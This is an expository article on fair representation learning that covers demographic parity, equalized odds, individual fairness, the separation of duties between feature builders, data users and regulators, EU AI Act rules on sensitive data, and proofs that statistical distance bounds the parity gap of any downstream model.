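# Fair representations: building debiased features once, reusing them across tasks, and separating the duties of builders and data users

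## What a fair representation is

A fair representation is a version of data about people, transformed to remove as much information as possible about a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Its maker passes it on in place of the original records, and others train predictive models on it. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced the idea in *Learning Fair Representations* and claimed that anyone could make any classification algorithm fair by running it on the transformed data. Much of the later research has examined when that claim holds.

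### The parts of a decision

A bank must decide whether to lend to an applicant. It has raw data X about the applicant, such as income, debts, job and postcode. The sensitive attribute S is the applicant's membership in group A or group B. The bank wants to know the target Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. It cannot observe Y in advance, so it trains a model on past loans whose outcomes it knows. The model turns X into a decision Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means approval. Often the model produces a score first, and the bank approves everyone above some threshold.

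Such a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) describe several causes in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. The training data may reflect past human bias. For example, a model meant to predict crime learns from arrests, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. If the same feature means different things in the majority and the minority, a model that minimises average error will also fit the majority and make larger errors on the minority. Their example is the SAT, a US college entrance test, when only pupils in the majority sit it several times and report their best score. Lending data are also incomplete, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

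### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting S does not make data fair if other columns can stand in for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this approach, which they call "fairness through unawareness", for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Postcode is the classic example. Suppose that 90 of 100 applicants from group A live north of a river and 80 of 100 from group B live south of it. Someone who guesses each applicant's group from the address alone will be right for 170 of the 200. A model can disadvantage group B without guessing anyone's group, just by learning that southern addresses go with lower scores. Lenders discriminated by address long before machine learning through redlining, the practice of withholding financial services from whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or not white.

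Some proxies are even cruder. University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, which describes a widely used set of US census records, lists a column called "relationship" whose values include "Wife" and "Husband", so deleting the sex column hides very little. Richer data makes the problem worse. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out that months or years of online activity may encode group membership without anyone having noticed the pattern. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

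Ignoring S can also cause harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose ablest students go into engineering and a majority whose ablest go into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for economics degrees will overlook the minority's ablest students. Someone in the process has to know which group each person belongs to in order to treat the groups fairly.

### Three definitions of fairness

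The literature defines fair treatment in several ways. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 | 32 |
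| Approved, among those who would not | 8 | 12 |
| Approved in total | 56 | 44 |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires that both groups receive the positive decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. Here it is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, so the model fails. Some regulators prefer the ratio of the rates. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) mentions the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The ratio here is 0.44 / 0.56, or about 0.79, which would fall just short of that rule if these were hiring decisions.

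*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares people whose outcomes are alike:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (approvals among those who would not repay) and false negative rate (refusals among those who would). In the table, both rates are 20 percent in each group, so the model that failed demographic parity satisfies equalized odds exactly.

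Hardt and colleagues had two objections to parity, which the same example illustrates. First, parity forbids a bank with perfect foresight from approving exactly the people who would repay, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. To approve 50 from each, the bank would have to refuse ten people in group A who would repay and lend to ten in group B who would not. Second, parity permits plainly bad treatment. The bank could choose 50 good borrowers from group A and pick 50 people from group B at random, of whom about 30 would default. The approval rates would match, but the defaults would then look like evidence against group B. Dwork and colleagues list this among the abuses that parity allows, and Hardt and colleagues add that it can happen unintentionally when a lender has little data on one group.

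Equalized odds also has a weakness, since it treats the recorded outcome Y as correct. If the records are biased, as arrest records may be, then equalizing error rates against them preserves the bias. McNamara and colleagues note that a measure that does not use past decisions, such as parity, may then be more suitable. Which measure is better therefore depends on how much one trusts Y.

A model usually cannot satisfy both parity and equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the parity gap always equals the difference in the groups' repayment rates times the difference between the approval rates for people who would repay and people who would not. In the table, that is (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. So when the groups repay at different rates, the gap closes only if the model approves people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, which makes it useless.

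A related conflict became public in 2016, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased in its errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it marked Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that if the groups reoffend at different rates, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups.

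Parity and equalized odds both concern averages over groups, and as Chouldechova and Roth stress, an average guarantees nothing to any particular person. *Individual fairness*, which comes from Dwork and colleagues, requires similar decisions for similar people:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people, d(x, x′) measures how much they differ in respects that matter to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, M(x) gives the probabilities of each decision for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their probabilities of approval. Suppose an applicant from group A and one from group B have almost the same finances, at a distance of 0.05. If the bank approves one with probability 0.70, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. A sharp cut-off breaks this rule because two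 similar people just either side of it get probabilities of 1 and 0, so Dwork and colleagues use randomised decisions.

Individual fairness is difficult to apply because someone has to specify, through d, how similar any two applicants are, both within and across groups. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Chouldechova and Roth go further and say that agreeing on the measure would already require solving a substantial problem of fairness. Individual fairness also doesn't guarantee parity unless the two groups as a whole are close together under d. Most work on fair representations therefore aims at one of the group definitions and tries to preserve individual fairness where possible.

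### Three places to intervene

Whichever definition one picks, there are three points at which to enforce it: the data, the training of the model, and the model's decisions.

The decisions, which come last, are the easiest to change. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model alone and adjust its outputs, using a separate threshold for each group and, where necessary, some randomness. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, the correction consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision, and a small linear program finds the best values. This method requires the bank to know every applicant's S at the moment of decision.

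Intervening during training changes what the model optimises. Kamishima and colleagues added to ordinary logistic regression a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the decision and the sensitive attribute. Zemel and colleagues used this method as a comparison. The method works only if whoever trains the model is willing to include the penalty.

Fairness can also be pursued by changing the data. An early method by Kamiran and Calders, one of those Zemel and colleagues compared, relabelled the most promising rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted in the training set until the groups' acceptance rates matched. McNamara and colleagues object that a bank which cares about accuracy has no incentive to predict altered labels. They change only the features X and leave the outcomes Y alone, as fair representations generally do. The changed data can then go to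 a party that has no interest in fairness, which is the main argument for dividing the duties.

### Representations and encoders

A representation, Z, is a new description of each person computed from the original description, X. The function that computes it is called the encoder, f, so Z = f(X), or Z = f(X, S) if the encoder may also use the sensitive attribute, S. Z can be a category, as in the method of Zemel and colleagues, or a list of real numbers produced by a neural network, as in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018).

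A simple encoder replaces each applicant's income with its rank within the applicant's own group. Someone from group A who earns $52,000 and someone from group B who earns $41,000 both become 0.70 if each earns more than 70 percent of their group. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, so a rank doesn't reveal the group, but it still separates better-paid applicants from worse-paid ones. Feldman and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova and Roth summarise, repair columns in a similar rank-preserving way. However, when columns are repaired one at a time, two of them may still reveal the group in combination, for instance if income and rent rise together in one group but not in the other. Later methods search for an encoder that treats all columns jointly.

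That search has two aims, which Zemel and colleagues set out and which pull against each other. Z should keep as much of the information in X as possible, and it should hide S. In the ideal case every value z of the representation is equally common in both groups:

P(Z = z | S = A) = P(Z = z | S = B), for every z

If Z hides S completely, any rule that uses Z alone approves both groups at the same rate. Hiding S and keeping the information in X are each easy to achieve alone. An encoder that gives everybody the same Z hides S completely but is useless to the bank, while one that copies X keeps all the information, including whatever X reveals about S. Practical methods give each aim a weight to find the best compromise.

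The aims conflict when the groups differ in their outcomes, because S then helps predict the outcome. Half of the 200 applicants in the table would repay, so a blind guess is right 50 percent of the time. Guessing from the group alone, "repays" for A and "defaults" for B, is right 60 percent of the time. An encoder that hides S must lose that advantage, along with any other information in X that is tied to S.

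How much information must be removed depends on the definition of fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, that is, if the target is more common in one group, then features that satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds carry no information about the target. They conclude that fair feature learning "as usually posed" is impossible. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion assumes that features must meet both criteria, which many builders don't need. Income ranks, for example, satisfy demographic parity because they have the same distribution in both groups, and they can still help to predict repayment. For approximate fairness, Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact limit on how much more often a decision can favour people who would repay than people who would not. The limit is the sum of the parity gap and the larger of the gaps in error rates, divided by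 the difference in base rates. For the bank's model this is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the difference between its approval rates of 80 percent for people who would repay and 20 percent for people who would not.

### The datasets that recur

Three collections of records supply much of the experimental evidence on fair representations.

- **UCI Adult** contains 48,842 people and 14 features from a 1994 US census survey, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with sex as the sensitive attribute.
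- **Heritage Health** consists of insurance claims and physician records from a prediction contest. Zemel and colleagues used 147,473 patients and predicted whether each would spend any time in hospital that year; Madras and colleagues describe over 60,000 patients and predicted an index of the risk of death. Both took age as the sensitive attribute.
- **The ProPublica recidivism data**, often just called COMPAS, cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, as *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, typically with race as the sensitive attribute. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) counts 7,215 records, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) works with 5,050.

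All three datasets are old, and small by present standards. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a replacement for Adult with 1,664,500 records from a single year of a later census survey. They also found a flaw in Adult that matters more than its small size. In 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the population but the 89th for women, so a model can score well on women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard logistic regression is right for 92.7 percent of women and 85 percent of people overall. When Ding and colleagues lowered the cut-off to about $25,000, close to the median, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more. Results on the original task may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair. Researchers still use the old data, however, and *FairSplit* (October 2026) reports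 results on both Adult and COMPAS.

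## Who builds the features, who predicts and who checks

If a bank cleans its own data, trains its own model and checks its own results, a fair representation has little advantage over a model trained to be fair. Fair representations are more useful when different parties do these jobs and do not fully trust each other.

### From an advertising network to a credit bureau

Dwork and colleagues proposed this division of duties in 2011, using an example from online advertising. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the tracking network x+1 collected people's browsing history, location and shopping habits and sorted the people into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The card company Capital One used a visitor's group to decide which credit cards to show. The fear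 was that Capital One might end up steering minorities towards worse offers, which is illegal.

Dwork and colleagues distinguished a trusted data owner (the network) from an untrusted vendor (Capital One). The owner assigns people to groups partly at random, with probabilities that must satisfy individual fairness. Within that limit, the vendor can state which assignments it prefers. The same measure of similarity can serve both an advertiser that wants people with good credit and one that wants people with poor credit.

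A vendor that relies only on the owner's groups cannot weaken the owner's fairness guarantee. Suppose the measure of similarity puts two visitors 0.05 apart, so their chances of landing in any group or set of groups differ by at most 0.05. If Capital One picks a card from the group alone, their chances of seeing any given card also differ by at most 0.05, whatever rule it follows. Dwork and colleagues concluded that the guarantee frees the vendor "from regulatory concerns". They expected a third party to supply the measure of similarity, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose.

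Zemel and colleagues, who included Dwork, saw two problems with this plan. It took the measure of similarity as given, and it covered only a fixed set of people, so it could not handle new applicants. They trained an encoder, based on a set of prototypes, that works for anyone whose data are available. Because the encoder is trained to hide S, its builder must know which group each person in the training data belongs to, but nobody has to specify beforehand how similar any two people are. An impartial party builds the encoder, and the vendor may use only its output.

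Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, dispute Zemel and colleagues' claim that a fair representation makes any classification algorithm fair. They prove that no fixed representation can guarantee fairness for every population and every task, unless it is too crude to be useful. The claim is more defensible for the population on which the builder measured fairness, but then somebody has to keep checking that the population has not changed.

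### Who sees what

McNamara and colleagues made the regulator a separate party and specified what information each party gets. In their example, the builder is a credit bureau, the data user is a bank and the regulator is a government authority.

1. The bureau trains an encoder on a sample of people whose X and S it knows.
2. It calculates guarantees about the cleaned data, Z. Those about fairness go to the authority and those about accuracy go to the bank.
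3. The bank receives Z for past borrowers, adds its own records of who repaid, and trains a model.
4. When somebody applies for a loan, the bureau encodes the applicant's data and the bank decides from the result.

| Party | Sees in training | Sees at the decision | Guarantees it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (bureau) | X and S | X | None |
| Data user (bank) | Z and Y | Z | Accuracy, cost of mistrust |
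| Regulator (authority) | Neither X nor Y | Nothing | Group and individual fairness |
| For comparison: one trusted party | X, S and Y | X | None needed |

In this scheme, nobody needs S as a separate input at decision time, although X may include or reveal it. Other encoders do need S. For example, Zemel and colleagues' encoder can weight the columns differently for each group, so its operator must know every new applicant's group.

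The cleaned data have the same columns as the original data, so the bank's analysts can still interpret them. The bank must also have no other way to get X, which may be hard to arrange. A credit bureau can withhold its own files, but banks usually collect application forms themselves and can see their customers' accounts.

### Why the builder needs no outcomes

The bureau never sees Y, so the bank doesn't have to share its loan records, which are commercially valuable. The bureau also doesn't have to know what the bank wants to predict, so it can supply the same features to an insurer or a landlord.

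It may seem odd that the bureau can promise the bank anything about accuracy without knowing who repaid. McNamara and colleagues do it by measuring how far the encoder moves each record:

error using Z ≤ error using X + average distance between x and f(x)

The error here is the average difference between the probability that the bank approves an applicant and the probability that the applicant would repay. Suppose a rule has an error of 0.10 on the original data, and the encoder moves records by 0.03 on average. The same rule then has an error of at most 0.13 on the cleaned records. This guarantee requires a rule under which a small change in the record makes only a small change in the probability of approval, which excludes a sharp cut-off. It also establishes only that a good rule exists, and the bank still has to find it.

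The authority's guarantee on group fairness is stronger than its guarantee on individual fairness. The first limits the parity gap of every rule that the bank could apply to Z. The second again shows only that a suitable rule exists, and the bank doesn't have to use that rule. If at most 1 percent of records move further than some small distance, there is a rule that treats similar people too differently in at most 2 percent of pairs, under a slightly loosened standard of similarity. All these figures also depend on quantities that the bureau has to estimate from a sample, and McNamara and colleagues left extending their theory to finite samples for later work.

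A builder can work without Y only if the regulator's definition of fairness doesn't use Y. Demographic parity doesn't, but equalized odds compares people who would repay with others who would repay, so the builder has to know who they are. When Madras and colleagues train an encoder for equalized odds, they give Y to the adversary, the model that tries to recover S during training. If the regulator chose equalized odds, the bank would have to share its loan records, and the guarantee would cover repayment but not the insurer's or the landlord's task. Building features without Y is meant to allow the most reuse, but it limits the regulator to demographic parity, which has the drawbacks that Hardt and colleagues pointed out.

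### One company with many teams

The three parties can belong to one organisation. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that holds a large amount of data about its users. Engineers, sales staff and marketers all want to make their own predictions from it. The company's leadership acts as regulator and chooses the definition of fairness. One team builds the representation, and the others train whatever models they like on it, without having to think about fairness.

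They argue that this arrangement reduces the work of auditing. If every team trained on raw data, the leadership would have to audit each model separately, which would mean eighty audits a year for twenty teams that each retrain four times a year. With a shared representation, it can examine the features instead and has to trust only one team. This works only if the examination covers every model the teams might train, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Pouget and colleagues note that some methods come with a proved limit on how unfair any such model can be, while others allow only an estimate.

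McNamara and colleagues also think the roles are worth separating within one organisation, because this makes the process more transparent. The separation is weaker there, however, because the leadership that sets the standard also profits from accurate predictions and can give a team the raw data to meet a deadline. An outside authority has less reason to release that data.

### What the data user wants

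How much a representation has to hide depends on who will use it. Madras and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data user. Lechner and colleagues use slightly different names for these and add a third.

- **An indifferent user** wants accurate predictions and doesn't care whether they are fair. The representation is good enough if every model with the highest possible accuracy is fair.
- **An adversarial user** wants to discriminate, even at the expense of accuracy. Every model that anyone could train on the representation must then be fair.
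- **A fairness-seeking user** wants a fair model that is still reasonably accurate. It is enough that at least one of the most accurate models, or nearly the most accurate, is fair.

Suppose the bureau provides two features: each applicant's income rank within their own group, and whether they live north or south of the river. As before, 90 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in the north. Suppose repayment depends only on the rank, and applicants in the upper half of their group are more likely than not to repay. An indifferent bank will approve the upper half of each group and ignore the address, so the parity gap is zero. An adversarial bank can approve everyone in the north and refuse everyone else, which makes the gap 0.7.

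Now suppose that applicants with ranks between 0.4 and 0.6 repay exactly half the time. The bank loses no accuracy if it approves the northerners among them and refuses the southerners. If address and rank are unrelated within each group, this rule creates a gap of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 between the groups. A bank that is indifferent to fairness might choose it by accident, so these features are safe only with a bank that seeks fairness.

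According to Lechner and colleagues, most research on fair representations is designed to protect against the adversarial user. One reason is that this protection also covers other users, since a bank that isn't trying to discriminate cannot produce a larger gap than the worst one possible. Madras and colleagues account for both threats when they train their encoder. A classifier stands in for the indifferent user and keeps the features useful, while the adversary stands in for the user who wants to discriminate.

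Withholding S can hinder a bank that wants to be fair. Without S, the bank cannot measure its own parity gap or set the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed for the two groups, so it has to rely on the builder.

*Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse* (Maio and Chaintreau, 2020) argues that hiding the group is often unnecessary. It considers a data broker that sells to advertisers who care only about profit. If the broker knows roughly how the advertisers make money, it can arrange the data so that their most profitable choice is also a fair one.

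In the loan example, 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would repay. Suppose the broker knows who would repay, and the bank gains one point for every correct decision. The broker merges 20 of the good borrowers in group A with the 40 bad ones, so that the bank cannot tell these 60 people apart. Since two thirds of them would default, the bank does best to refuse them all. It then approves the other 40 good borrowers in group A and the 40 in group B. The approval rates match, even though the bank can see which group everyone belongs to. The bank makes 20 mistakes, the fewest possible under any rule with equal approval rates.

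This approach gives up much of what the original scheme offered. The builder must know what the data user is trying to predict, and an adversarial user could discriminate at will. Maio and Chaintreau exclude such users from their model and warn that a new firm with different aims might find an unfair choice more profitable. The approach is therefore better suited to serving a few known customers than to releasing data for unforeseen uses.

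### The temptation to test with a weak model

Unless the builder can prove that the features Z hide the sensitive attribute S, the evidence usually comes from a test. Someone trains a model to recover S from Z, or to make decisions from Z, and measures how unfair the result is. McNamara and colleagues object that such a test shows only that one particular model was not unfair. They add that a data user who wants accuracy has a perverse incentive to test with a weak model, because if the features pass, the user gets to keep data that contain more information than they should.

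A builder that sells its features benefits, as the buyer does, from a test that finds nothing wrong, because each piece of information the encoder removes can make the features less valuable. Madras and colleagues observe that a data owner who cared only about the buyer's accuracy would supply as much data as possible.

A weak test can be misleading. For example, suppose Z records whether a person's income and rent are each high or low.

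| Income and rent | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 50 | 0 |
| Both low | 50 | 0 |
| High income, low rent | 0 | 50 |
| Low income, high rent | 0 | 50 |

Half of each group has a high income and half of each group pays a high rent, so neither column alone helps predict a person's group. Together they identify it, because income and rent match for everyone in group A and for no one in group B. A small decision tree that uses both columns classifies all 200 people correctly. An ordinary logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each column, predicts the group correctly only half the time, so somebody who tested the data with this model would wrongly report that they don't reveal the group. A bank could then use the same data to approve all of group A and none of group B, by approving everyone whose income and rent match.

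An honest builder can make the same mistake. Madras and colleagues warn that if the adversary is too weak, the data owner will underestimate how unfair an adversarial user could be. They therefore give the adversary Z itself, which contains more information than the final predictions. It would also be safer if nobody who gains from a pass could choose the test. The authority could run the strongest models it has, or demand a proof that covers all models. Either way, the checker needs a sample of people whose S is known.

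### Who may hold the sensitive attribute

Many organisations don't have demographic data. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2022 paper by Andrus and Villeneuve from the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains why. Privacy law restricts collecting data on race, religion and sexuality, and company lawyers tend to advise against it unless the law requires it. A company that discovers discrimination in its own system may also become liable if it has no plan to correct it.

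Organisations that want the data can ask people directly, pay workers to label people, or infer the attribute from other information. Asking gives the most accurate answers, but many people decline. Labelling is expensive and less accurate. Inference is cheap and common, although Andrus and Villeneuve consider it the least accurate of the three when used alone. One widespread US method infers race from surname and postcode, and distinguishes only six census categories. An encoder trained on such guesses learns to hide the guessed group, so its features may still contain traces of the real one.

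In the European Union, the rules a builder faces depend on which attribute the features are meant to hide. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists them: race and ethnicity, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and health data, biometric data used to identify someone, and a person's sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a builder who wanted to hide sex, as in most work on the Adult data, would face only the ordinary rules on personal data. A builder who wanted to hide race would need a special legal basis.

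Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, was meant to supply one. It would have allowed providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring of individuals, to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Shortly before that paragraph was due to apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026.

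The new article distinguishes providers from deployers. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Article 4a covers both, for high-risk systems and for others. It permits this use of the data only where it is strictly necessary, and on these conditions:

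- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits on reuse and up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends;
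- its records explain why it needed them.

The ban on access by other parties fits the scheme in that the bureau keeps S and the bank gets only Z. But a bank that had collected data on race under this article could not pass it to the bureau, so the bureau would need its own source. An outside auditor could not simply borrow the bank's data either. It is also unclear how the ban applies to imperfectly cleaned features from which a good model can still infer many people's race.

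The duty to delete the data is harder to reconcile with a representation meant for long-term use. A builder may need S again when the population changes, and an encoder that takes S as an input needs it for every new applicant. Article 4a may allow either use if it is strictly necessary to correct bias, but the builder would have to justify keeping the data or collecting it again.

It is also unclear whether every builder qualifies. The Act lists six kinds of operator: providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. Preparing data for others does not by itself make a firm one of these. The firm would have to argue that its encoder is itself an AI system or model, which is plausible for a trained neural network but less so for a simple table of income ranks.

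### Who answers for a discriminatory decision

Under the AI Act, a bank that trains its own credit model and puts it into service is the provider of a high-risk system. It will have to examine its training data for bias and take measures against any it finds, even if someone else prepared the features. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a fairness guarantee would relieve the vendor of regulatory worries, but the Act leaves these duties with the bank. These obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 4a already applies, partly so that providers can prepare.

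The bank is responsible for detecting bias, but under the scheme it doesn't have S, the attribute it needs for this. It could collect S itself, as Article 4a may allow, but then it would hold the information the scheme was designed to keep from it. Otherwise it must rely on what the bureau tells it.

Article 25 of the Act gives the provider of a high-risk system some right to information from its suppliers. Under paragraph 4, as amended in July 2026, the provider must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A bureau that encodes each applicant's data for a bank would probably fall under this rule. Tools and components that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence are exempt,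 so a bank that downloaded an encoder under such a licence could not count on this help.

Under another part of Article 25, if the bureau markets its encoder as a general AI system and the bank adapts it for credit scoring, the bank becomes the provider of the new high-risk system and the bureau is no longer responsible as its provider. The amended paragraph 2 still requires the bureau to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, reporting known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The bureau can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the idea of features that are safe for any purpose, because a builder who relied on it would be ruling out lending and hiring, the uses for which fairness matters most.

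The European Union also made breaches of these two paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for smaller companies.

The law also provides for a regulator, but gives it a narrower role than the scheme does. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and for banks that will usually be the financial supervisor. But the Act does not set a maximum parity gap or choose between parity and equalized odds. Technical standards could give companies more guidance, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. For now, whoever trains the model has to decide what to measure, a choice the scheme would give to the regulator.

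The credit bureau and the company with many teams are hypothetical examples, and McNamara and colleagues did not settle where their model would be suitable in practice. The closest real cases that Andrus and Villeneuve mention are Meta and Airbnb, which by 2022 had begun to explore having a third party hold sensitive data for fairness assessments. With encryption, such a party can help calculate results for whole groups without revealing any individual's attribute to the company. This separates checking from predicting, but the company's models can keep using the same features.

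## Why fair features limit every model trained on them

The builder of debiased features cannot know what models other people will train on them, so dividing duties between builders and data users works only if some property of the features limits what all those models can do. Such a property exists for demographic parity, and the proof takes a few lines. Equalized odds and individual fairness also have guarantees, but these require more from the data user.

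### The distance between the groups

Suppose the credit bureau sorts applicants into three categories and tells the bank only each applicant's category. The table gives the share of each group in each category, first for cleaned features and then for raw ones.

| Category | Cleaned: A | Cleaned: B | Difference | Raw: A | Raw: B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
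| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The *statistical distance* between the groups, also called total variation distance, is the sum of the positive differences. Each group's shares sum to 1, so the negative differences have the same total with a minus sign. The distance is 0.1 for the cleaned features and 0.5 for the raw ones.

No model that decides from the category alone can have a parity gap larger than this distance. Let p_A(z) and p_B(z) be the shares of the two groups in category z, and let g(z) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the bank approves someone in that category. Then:

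parity gap = | Σ g(z) × (p_A(z) − p_B(z)) |

1. The sum is largest if the bank approves everyone in the categories with a positive difference and no one in those with a negative difference. It then equals the distance.
2. The sum is smallest if the bank does the reverse. It then equals minus the distance.
3. Any other choice of g(z) gives a sum between these two, so the gap is at most the distance.

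With three categories, every rule is easy to check. If the bank approves only category 1 of the cleaned features, it approves 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Approving only category 3 gives 20 and 30 percent, and approving only category 2 gives 30 percent of each. The remaining rules either reverse one of these three, which leaves the gap the same size, or approve everyone or no one, so the gap never exceeds 0.1. With the raw features, approving only category 1 gives rates of 70 and 20 percent, a gap of 0.5.

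The result also holds for continuous features. Madras and colleagues define the statistical distance as the largest difference that any yes-or-no test on Z can produce between the groups, and a model that approves or refuses people is one such test.

The proof doesn't depend on the outcome Y, the type of model or the bank's intentions, so the bound covers a bank that predicts repayment, an insurer that predicts claims and a firm that wants to discriminate. It also covers combinations of their decisions, such as being refused by both the bank and the insurer, as long as each firm uses only Z. The guarantee no longer holds if a decision also depends on something else related to the group, such as a separate threshold for each group or extra data from another source. The distance must also be the one for the people the bank decides about, who may differ from those the bureau studied.

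### Every model is also a guess at the group

Madras and colleagues prove the same bound using the adversary that predicts each person's group from Z. Its score is the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group B, minus 1. The score is 0 for guessing without Z and 1 for perfect identification.

Any model that approves group A more often can serve as such an adversary by guessing "A" for everyone it approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. The bank in the earlier loan example approved 56 of 100 people in group A and refused 56 of 100 in group B. Its adversary therefore scores 0.56 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, which equals the bank's parity gap. Madras and colleagues describe this adversary as guessing the opposite of the model's output, because they write approval as 1 and the favoured group as 0. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this one. The same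 argument applies to every other model trained on the features, so the best adversary's score is an upper limit on all their parity gaps.

If the adversary saw only one model's decisions instead of Z, its best score would be that model's gap, which would not limit the gap of any other model. Madras and colleagues point out that training an encoder against this weaker adversary amounts to adding one classifier's gap to the objective.

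McNamara and colleagues express the bound through the *balanced error rate*, the average of the two groups' error rates when someone guesses their group:

balanced error = ½ × P(guess B | S = A) + ½ × P(guess A | S = B)

parity gap ≤ 1 − 2 × lowest balanced error

The best guesser picks "B" whenever group B's share of the people with a given value of Z is at least its share of the whole population. For the cleaned features, that means "A" in category 1 and "B" in the other two. These guesses are wrong for 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so the lowest balanced error is 0.45 and the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. For the raw features, the same guesses are wrong for 30 and 20 percent, so the lowest balanced error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5.

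These bounds agree because they describe the same quantity. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) states that the highest balanced accuracy in guessing the group equals one half plus half the statistical distance. The bound is tight because a bank can always reach it by using the best guess at the group as its decision.

The balancing matters when one group is much larger. Suppose 90 percent of applicants belong to group A. With the raw features, group A outnumbers group B even in category 3, which contains 9 percent of all applicants from group A and 5 percent from group B. The guesser with the highest ordinary accuracy therefore guesses "A" for everybody and is right 90 percent of the time, the same as without any features. An auditor who looked only at that accuracy would conclude that the features reveal nothing about group membership, although a bank could use them to create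 a gap of 0.5. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's errors within each group, and they construct an unbalanced dataset on which cross-entropy, the more usual training objective, misleads the adversary.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, express the parity gap of a yes-or-no decision in yet another way:

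parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the decision and the group vary together, and Var is the variance. With two groups of equal size, coded as 0 and 1, Var(S) is 0.25. The covariance in the loan example is 0.03, and 0.03 / 0.25 again gives 0.12. Luo and colleagues use this identity to search for the worst model by training one to maximize the covariance between its output and S.

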